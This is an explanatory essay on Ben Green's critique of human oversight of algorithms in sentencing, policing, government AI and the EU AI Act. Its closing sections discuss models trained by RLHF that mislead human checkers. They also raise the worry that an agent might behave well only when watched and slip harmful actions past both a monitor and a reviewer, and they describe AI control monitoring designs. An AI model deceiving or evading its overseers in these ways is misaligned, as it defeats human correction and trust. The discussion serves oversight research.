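In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, the tool at the centre of the ProPublica dispute, when sentencing. Despite concerns about the tool's errors and biases and the defendant's right to due process, the court allowed judges to see the scores, together with a list of warnings, and said that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score.

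Green argues that this reasoning defeats itself. If a score is not allowed to change any sentence, a judge has no reason to look at it. If it is allowed to change some sentences, the defendants in those cases face the same errors and due process problems that troubled the court. Their only protection is the judge's ability to give the score the right weight. Experiments with judges, law students and laypeople suggest that seeing a risk score makes people give risk more weight, and Green and Chen's participants did not seem to notice the change.

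The court's general rule is not a contradiction, because a score can be one consideration among several and affect a sentence without determining it. But this means that scores will change some sentences, so the court can no longer rely on the fact that this score changed nothing. It must rely on judges to limit a score's influence, and the evidence that they can is poor.

### Institutional oversight

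Green proposes institutional oversight, under which an agency must justify an algorithm with evidence and win democratic approval before using it. He does not want governments to ban all algorithms or let them run unsupervised.

The agency would begin by checking for red lines, which are uses that no gain in accuracy could make acceptable. Green would put police facial recognition behind one. If the algorithm crosses no red line, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. Discretion matters most when an official has to balance vague or conflicting goals in an individual case. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests on the task at hand and be open to inspection, and the standard rises with the cost of a mistake. Green combines the two considerations in a table:

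| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Pretrial release requires discretion because a judge must weigh liberty against risk. The judge would therefore still make the decision even if the risk score were excellent, and the court would need proof that the score helped. But when a decision is rule-bound and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse.

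If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must test the two together before adopting it. Green suggests testing laypeople first, because such experiments are quick and harm nobody, and then the officials who would use the tool. The agency could go ahead only if the tool improved people's decisions and people proved able to oversee it. It would then keep monitoring the officials, for instance by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group.

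The public, or a body accountable to it, would make the final decision. For cities, Green's model is the surveillance ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department there must publish a report on any surveillance technology it wants, and the city council discusses the report in an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he would extend notice-and-comment, the procedure American agencies use to make regulations. The agency announces a proposal, takes public comments and explains how the final version responds to them, and a court can review whether it did so.

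### Worse than what?

Much of the evidence against human oversight shows that people using an algorithm do worse than the algorithm would alone. This differs from doing worse than people without an algorithm, and the two failures matter to different agencies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI. The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, when most of the systems studied were older kinds of AI.

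An agency whose officials now decide unaided might therefore benefit from giving them a good tool. The results are less encouraging for an agency that wants its officials to correct a tool that already performs well. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, losses were especially common in decision tasks, and that human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was better than the people. This supports Green, since governments usually justify using an algorithm on the grounds that it predicts better than people do. However, the experiments varied widely, so the averages may not predict the results in any single office well.

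Averages also do not show which mistakes a reviewer catches. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gave each case a score from 1 to 20, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the cases it rated most dangerous. A technical fault sometimes caused the tool to calculate the score from wrong data. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it.

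This study of officials' real decisions shows that people can sometimes resist an algorithm's errors, something Green doubts they can do. The staff had information the tool lacked, since they knew what the caller had said. But most of the errors were mild, and a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model would have given with correct data. The study therefore shows that staff resisted scores based on faulty inputs, but not whether they would notice that the model itself was mistaken about a family. Green mentions the study in half a sentence and contrasts it with other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse.

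A study of face recognition tests the Detroit problem more closely. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed pairs of faces to 801 untrained volunteers. Most pairs were of different people whom commercial software would wrongly match. The volunteers caught more than 90% of the false matches that occur at looser security settings and about 80% of those at the strictest setting tested, where the faces are more alike. They also failed to confirm a third of the genuine matches. Even so, a reviewer who stopped four in five false matches would be a valuable safeguard.

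The volunteers did not know what the software had decided, though, and a detective usually does. Knowing the decision can strongly influence a person's judgment. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. However, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked the paperwork in debt cases and found only a small tendency to follow the AI's mistakes.

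Better design might therefore help. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this result from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, which agrees with Green and Chen's finding that people did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's score. A police department could likewise have officers compare photographs before they learn whether the software found a match.

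Explanations also look more useful than they did in 2022. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI assistance improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI explained its answers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, found explanations promising when people also learned how their cases turned out. Both findings come from comparing experiments that differed in other ways too. People can also perform better on average without getting better at spotting the AI's errors, which was Green's concern.

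Green accepts that design could improve oversight, but says it is an open question by how much. He adds that a perfect reviewer, like a perfect risk score, would remove only errors, and would make a tool with an unjust purpose harder to challenge. Experiments on reviewers can't refute this argument, but it will persuade only people who already agree that the purpose is unjust.

### Replies and doubts about the remedy

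Later writers mostly accept Green's evidence but disagree about what to do with it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers are unreliable, and adds that they may have harmful incentives as well as too little competence. He would keep them but build distrust of them into the rules, for example by making them justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having them decide in groups. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, also treats oversight as a necessary safeguard but criticises the Act's assumptions about human judgment. Green would agree that some decisions need a person, but he wants an agency to prove that oversight works before it adopts the tool, while these writers concentrate on improving the oversight that the law already requires.

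Green's remedy, institutional oversight, has less evidence behind it than he demands of an agency. He faults human oversight for resting on untested assumptions, but offers no study in which institutional oversight led to better decisions. Under his plan, the agencies and developers who want an algorithm would run many of the tests themselves. Public approval could delay tools that would help people, and a vendor with lawyers can submit more comments than a defendant awaiting trial. An approved report could also give a bad algorithm the same unearned credibility that Green thinks a human reviewer gives it. His best defence is that a city council can refuse a tool outright, while a reviewer can only reject its recommendations one at a time.

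Parts of the plan would be useful even to an agency that rejected the rest. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that a defendant's race helps predict when judges depart from a score, but also that some judges outperform the algorithm. A court that monitored overrides, as Green recommends, could learn which of its judges improve on the tool.

### The law in 2026

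The most important law on the subject is the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee, override and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias. This awareness offers little protection if the bias persists after training, as Green's sources found.

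The article is stricter about software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration and border authorities from this requirement if they consider two checks disproportionate, so a European case like Detroit's could fall within the exception.

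None of this applies yet, because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

The Act contains some of what Green asked for. It prohibits certain uses outright, though he considered the list in the 2021 proposal minimal. It also requires, as the proposal did, that high-risk systems be assessed before use. Article 14 comes close to his central demand by requiring that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it does not require anyone to test whether they can. The Act also does not make adoption depend on public approval.

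Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in the United States. He finds the idea in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in new state legislation, some of which also requires impact assessments and oversight structures within agencies. An impact assessment resembles the written justification that Green wants, but an agency can usually publish one and proceed without anyone's permission. City ordinances like the one in Cambridge already provide for public approval, but they cover surveillance technology and not the risk scores that courts and welfare agencies use.

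## Government AI, the 2026 book and frontier AI, 2023–2026

While Cambridge requires city departments to justify each surveillance technology before the council votes on it, the US federal government set out in 2025 to adopt AI quickly and almost everywhere. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order that January, and Elon Musk led it for its first four months, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. In February Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran the technology team at the General Services Administration, outlined an "AI-first strategy". He wanted to halve the agency's budget and suggested using AI to find redundant contracts, detect fraud and automate much of federal employees' work.

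### What Green expected of DOGE

Green (2025), in *DOGE Plan to Push AI Across the US Federal Government is Wildly Dangerous*, predicted that the plan would lead to many baseless accusations of fraud and waste. He cited as a precedent MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency adopted to catch fraudulent claims and replace a third of its staff. MiDAS was wrong in 93% of its accusations, but it looked like a success by the agency's own goals because it multiplied the number of suspected frauds by five and the agency's revenues by 23. The people accused spent years in litigation to get their money back, and for many of them the charge stayed on their record and kept them out of jobs.

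Green blames such failures on engineers who mistake an unfamiliar process for a simple one. He and his colleagues asked computer scientists to write software that tells people whether they are eligible for bankruptcy relief. The programmers finished quickly, and one said the job seemed "very simple", but their tools were full of errors and misreadings of the law. Even so, 79% said they would be comfortable with their tool replacing bankruptcy judges.

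He expected DOGE to misread federal records in the same way. Agencies often split a large programme into several contracts for different parts of the work, and an AI tool may mistake these for duplicates. Musk had claimed, without evidence, that the government could save a trillion dollars by removing waste and fraud. A team with that target worries more about missing fraud than about accusing an honest contractor. Green feared that officials would cancel contracts without notice or appeal, and with no explanation beyond the AI's output.

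In February DOGE claimed $16.5 billion in savings from cancelled contracts, but many of those contracts had ended years earlier, and after corrections the figure was closer to $8 billion. Green acknowledged that outsiders did not know what part AI had played, so the list of savings is better evidence of carelessness with data than of a failure of AI. A later case at the Department of Veterans Affairs involved AI directly. Green told Hendrix (2025), in *Following DOGE, US States Pursue 'Efficiency' Initiatives*, that a new employee had taken one day to write the software that selected contracts to cut.

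Musk's false claim about Social Security complicates Green's diagnosis. Musk had complained online that millions of people over 100 were getting payments. The database does list them as alive, because its death records have gaps, but almost none of them receive anything. In March Green treated this as a blunder that any Social Security expert could have prevented. By September, he told Hendrix, reporters had found that DOGE's own engineer at the agency had tried to correct Musk, who didn't care. If so, engineers with a better grasp of government data would not have solved the problem. Green now described AI as a way to speed up cuts while giving officials "a little bit of cover". They could blame the software, whereas Detroit's police chief had blamed his officers for a bad match.

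### Advice for governments that mean well

In *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks* (June 2025), Green considers officials who sincerely want better services and names three obstacles they face. First, a model's score on a test such as the bar exam is weak evidence of how well it would do a lawyer's job. Second, a tool may predict something other than what staff need to know. Caseworkers in Allegheny County often ignored the county's tool because it predicted a child's safety over two years, while they cared about the child's immediate safety. Third, even when a tool's advice is relevant, people are bad at judging which advice to trust.

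Part of the essay is out of date. Green wrote that AI could not manage the security rules, complex codebases and maintenance that real software work involves, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The other two obstacles depend less on the model's ability. A better model would still be unhelpful if it predicted the wrong thing, and its rarer mistakes could be harder to spot. Green advises that, before adopting a tool, a government should demand evidence that the tool is reliable for the intended purpose, that workers find it useful, and that it improves their decisions.

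Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) found that DOGE had saved little money and produced few successful examples of automation, but it did not conclude that governments should give up on AI. DOGE's present status is unclear, according to Brookings, but its approach spread. Maddy Dwyer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Hendrix that 29 states had tried to set up their own efficiency programmes and 16 had succeeded. Five of the 29 explicitly called for AI to help find inefficiencies.

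Rules on adoption may matter less than having people who can apply them. Jennifer Pahlka (2024), who founded the civic technology group Code for America, told a Senate committee that agencies could face tight constraints and still get bad outcomes, or rush into AI and still miss the benefits. She thought the results would depend on their capacity and competence. Institutional oversight depends on these too, because an agency without skilled staff cannot run the tests Green wants. He would probably agree, since one of his complaints about DOGE was that it fired a third of the US Digital Service and closed 18F, two teams that had helped agencies use technology well.

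### *Algorithmic Realism*, the book

Green's criticism of DOGE did not rule out AI that helps people, and his second book, *Algorithmic Realism*, published by MIT Press in October 2026, is about how to build it. In the book, he answers the question he recalls hearing most often when he warned other data scientists about algorithms that pass technical tests but still do harm: "How do I do that?"

For Green, "the ultimate test" of an algorithm's attributes is "the impacts it generates in practice". He adapted the idea from the American pragmatist philosopher William James, who held that the test of what a truth means is the conduct it inspires. Green wants data scientists to ask whether an algorithm can improve efforts to deal with a problem, rather than whether it can accurately predict it.

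Most of the book is a workflow. Green set out an early version in slides for a 2024 talk, where preparing data and training a model, the familiar part of data science, make up only one stage of four:

| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Scoping the problem | Identify a bad situation, diagnose its causes, develop strategies for reform |
| Formulating the problem | Set concrete goals, decide what data science could contribute, define something to predict |
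| Developing the model | Prepare the data, train the model, evaluate its predictions |
| Implementation | Anticipate impacts and reduce harms, put the algorithm to use, measure impacts and reduce harms |

The book extends the process to the point where an agency retires the algorithm. In Memphis, the first stage could have shown that the city had no money to act on the model's predictions.

Green's work for Boston's ambulance service shows the early steps in practice. His 2020 article with Viljoen draws on this work to describe how a request for faster response times led the city to create a team for callers who needed social services. In *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, a review for the French site Dans les algorithmes, Guillaud (2026) adds from the book that these calls clustered in a few neighbourhoods and peaked in the late afternoon and early evening. Finding such patterns required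 only modest data science, and Green concluded that an analysis should be only as complex as the project's goals require.

Boston has since compared calls involving the new team with similar calls that other crews handled. The new team's calls had significantly shorter response times and led to fewer trips to emergency departments, so ambulances spent fewer hours on them. The comparison was observational, and the team worked mainly in one part of the city, so some of the difference may come from the area or the kind of call.

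Boston was a fortunate case, because faster ambulances and better care for homeless callers went together. In pretrial release, a policy that keeps more people out of jail may also allow some additional crimes, and judging the policy by its impacts doesn't settle how many additional crimes to accept in exchange for fewer people in jail. The test also has a practical drawback, because an engineer can measure accuracy on old records, but an algorithm's full impact becomes clear only after somebody has used it on people. The workflow's solution is to anticipate harms before launch, which depends on the kind of forecast that failed in Memphis.

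The book is more hopeful than Green's earlier work. On its website, Penguin Random House promises a "renewed, but realistic, optimism". Green rejects the choice between "innovation" and "no innovation". He would like to see, for example, tools that protect low-income renters from harassment by landlords or help more people enrol in social services. Guillaud welcomes the book as a manual for people who work with data, and agrees with its premise that algorithms go wrong more often than not. But the method requires skills that data scientists rarely learn. Green says that none of his courses mentioned studying a social problem or learning how a public agency works. In his 2024 slides, he therefore also called for clinical courses, in which students work on real cases, and for journals to hold papers to a higher standard on social impact.

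### Data centres and frontier AI

Green engages most directly with the companies that build frontier models when he writes about their data centres. Nguyen and Green (2025), in *What Happens When Data Centers Come to Town*, argue that these sites raise local electricity bills and keep coal plants open, yet employ few people once construction ends. Green (2026), in *The Public is Getting Fed Up With Data Centers*, urges Democrats to campaign against them. In Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers* (2026), he calls for communities to have more say over whether to accept a data centre, much as he does for algorithms. His claims about tax breaks are hard to reconcile. In the 2025 brief, he and Nguyen write that tax breaks don't affect where companies build, but he told the Gazette that many projects are happening because of them. Ringquist (2026), in *To Change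 Data Centers, Flip the Narrative on Sustainability*, reports that local opposition cancelled or stalled projects worth $292 billion between May 2024 and March 2026. In *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* (Mounk, 2026), Masley, an independent writer, argues that fears about AI's water use are overblown.

Green has said little about frontier models, AI agents or extinction risk. His essays treat chatbots and coding agents as tools for government offices, and when describing the book he mentions AI agents only as a possible "tool du jour". Laux and others have discussed the problem of unreliable overseers in debates about the EU's AI Act. Applying Green's arguments to frontier model safety means extrapolating from his evidence about other systems.

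### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. A common safeguard is to make the agent ask a person before it takes a risky step. This resembles the "empty cycle" that Green and Chen described. People use the agent because it is faster or more skilled than they are, and then they have to judge whether its work is right.

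People seem to tire of approving each step an AI agent takes. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have switched from approving steps to watching for problems. The figures don't show how many bad actions either group caught.

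Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly measured the mistakes people make when checking language models' answers. The models were trained by a standard method to produce answers that people rate highly. This training made them no better at the tasks, but people checking their answers under time pressure approved wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The study covered answers rather than an agent's actions. It still goes beyond what Green found, because training had made the models more convincing, and the risk scores his participants misjudged had no such training.

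The difficulty is likely to grow. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

In some ways, though, an agent is easier to check than a risk score. A programmer can run an agent's code, test it and often undo it, whereas a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court. Green and Chen's participants were also lay people judging strangers. An engineer reviewing a change to familiar software knows far more, so the error rates in those experiments cannot be assumed to apply.

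Safety researchers also worry that a system might deceive its overseers, a danger that Green's evidence does not cover. COMPAS could be wrong or biased, but it had no goals and could not hide a mistake from a judge. An agent with a goal its users did not intend might behave well whenever it expected someone to look. This would undermine Green's remedy, because an agency that tests people and a tool together before adopting it assumes the tool will behave the same way afterwards.

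Researchers are trying to help human reviewers by giving them AI assistance, an approach Green's 2022 paper does not assess. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find faults in other models' code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. People working with it caught about as many as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) designed safeguards on the assumption that the model under review is trying to do harm. In one design, a weaker model that the developers trust rates how suspicious each piece of the stronger model's code looks, and people examine only the most suspicious pieces.

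The argument for keeping people in such a system is that even an unreliable check can be worth having alongside others. Suppose an automated monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and a human reviewer misses 50%. If their misses are unrelated, only 10% of harmful actions get past both, half as many as with the monitor alone. But if the reviewer also misses everything the monitor misses, 20% still get through. A deceptive model could cause this by making its harmful actions look ordinary to both.

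Green's argument about false comfort suggests a different objection. A company that can advertise human approval may release a riskier agent or spend less on its other safeguards, and the calculation above assumes that it does neither. His work on government does not show whether companies behave this way. It is easier to test whether the reviewer adds anything. A developer could have a team try to get harmful actions through the whole system, once with the human reviewer and once without.

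### Company promises and release decisions

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

Green has criticised a similar deal, in which technology companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to supply their data centres with electricity without burdening other customers. He thought the plan was unlikely to work because it was not binding and did not specify how the companies would do it. A critic could extend his ethics-washing charge to the accord. Google's Ethical AI team was also internal, and its leaders lost their jobs after criticising technology central to the company's business.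 An auditor who depends on a company for fees also has a reason to be lenient.

However, outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor far more easily than whether it has honoured a principle such as "fairness". To prove the charge, a critic would need to show that the companies used the accord to hold off binding rules. It would also matter whether the auditors can publish their findings and whether a bad report can delay a product. It is too early to judge the accord by what it changes, which is Green's own standard, because the deadline is still weeks away.

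There is some evidence that a company's internal safety work can stop a product. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI did part of what Green asks of a government agency by testing the model before release and accepting an unwelcome result. But the company set the standards, could have relaxed them on its own authority, and made the decision itself, with no stage at which the public could approve or refuse the model.

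Green's institutional oversight would be hard to apply to such a release. Cambridge's council can ask what a camera is for, but a frontier model has no single purpose, and nobody can test it on every task people will give it. It is also not obvious which public should vote on a product with users in many countries. The scheme works better for particular uses. A benefits agency that wanted a frontier model to assess claims could test it with its own staff and seek approval for that use alone. This would not address dangers that arise before any agency adopts the model, such as an AI agent exceeding its instructions during testing by its developer. A public regulator could review the release itself, but it would need staff who can interpret alignment tests, and Pahlka's warning about government capacity also applies there.
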